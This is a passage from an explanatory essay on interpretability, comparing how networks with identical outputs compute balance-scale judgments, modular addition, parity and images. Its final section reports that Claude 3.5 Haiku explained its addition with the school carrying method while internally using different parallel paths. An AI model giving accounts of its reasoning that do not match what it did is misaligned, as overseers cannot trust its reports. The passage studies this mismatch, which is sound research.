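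A unit that receives both weight and distance, as in Dawson and Zimmerman's network, can come closer to representing torque. If its connection strengths are logarithmic, three weights at distance four and four weights at distance three contribute the same amount to its net input, because ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 4 + ln 3. Later computation then depends only on the torque, not on the particular weight and distance that produced it. Claims that a network "uses the torque rule" call for caution, since two networks that never make a mistake can differ in whether they represent anything like a torque.

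Evans's criterion doesn't require knowledge to be available for other purposes, so the constructed network could have tacit knowledge of how weight and distance trade off without being able to find a missing weight. Halford and colleagues would deny that such a network understands the relation. Both verdicts could be correct because they concern different abilities.

### One function computed in several ways

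Researchers have since looked for differences of this kind in networks that learn other simple tasks. A popular one is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 plus 3 is 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock and reported that the networks learned two different procedures. Both procedures begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

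- In the "clock" procedure, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, and the total angle gives the answer. This requires multiplication, since cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*.
- In the "pizza" procedure, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. This does not require multiplying the inputs.

The procedures lead to different scores for a candidate answer *c*, where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the network's circle:

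clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes the pizza procedure unreliable when numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. A network with a different attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs) showed little of the pizza procedure's dependence on *a* − *b*.

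A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that these two algorithms are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of hidden units narrows the answer to a set of candidates spaced around the circle, and the correct answer is the one the groups agree on.

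Much the same team then examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They looked at groups of hidden units together instead of one at a time. In both the supposed clock network and the supposed pizza network, the inputs to a group formed the same filled disc, as expected if the network uses the pizza procedure. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

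Their own results do include a real difference, though. In a network without attention that received the two numbers side by side, the groups formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which takes four dimensions. Whether this counts as another way of adding depends on how abstractly one describes the procedure. The same is true on the balance scale, where multiplying weight by distance and adding their logarithms are different calculations that make the same comparison. Some features have so far recurred at every level of description. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which the learned solution to modular addition formed a circle.

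A study by He and colleagues used interventions to look for differences between networks that perform equally well. They trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were always right, but they differed in how many of their six hidden units were needed to carry this information with more than 90% success. Ten needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four. Larger models also differed. Three language models from the same family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the information passed through two attention heads (small components of a transformer) in one model and three in each of the others. The mechanisms are therefore not identical, but the models may still use the same rule, because two units and three units could carry the same information to the same next step.

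*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its colour. One came from a gradual search in which people repeatedly chose pictures they liked, and the other from ordinary training to reproduce the finished picture. In the first network, the skull's symmetry is visible in the internal activity. The second usually draws the left and right halves through separate pathways that have become entangled, so changing one connection can disturb both halves in unrelated ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

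McClelland's network, which had to learn about each arm of the scale separately, resembles the trained skull in this respect. Even in the constructed network, the strength for four weights is ln 4 on the left and −ln 4 on the right, but nothing links the two numbers, so damaging one leaves the other unchanged. A person who understands the scale presumably knows one fact about four weights and applies it to both arms. By Evans's criterion this is a real difference, and no set of answers from the undamaged network would reveal it.

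Kumar and colleagues ask whether large language models might also have disordered mechanisms behind good answers, which can't be determined from the skull. A language model can describe how it reached an answer, so researchers can compare its description with its mechanism. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

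The model had probably learned to describe addition from explanations that people wrote, and learned to add by predicting text that contained sums. That training does not require the model's description to match its method. Siegler could treat children's explanations as a clue to their rules because their answers usually matched their explanations. The school method also gives 95, so comparing the model's explanation with its answer in the same way would not have exposed the mismatch.
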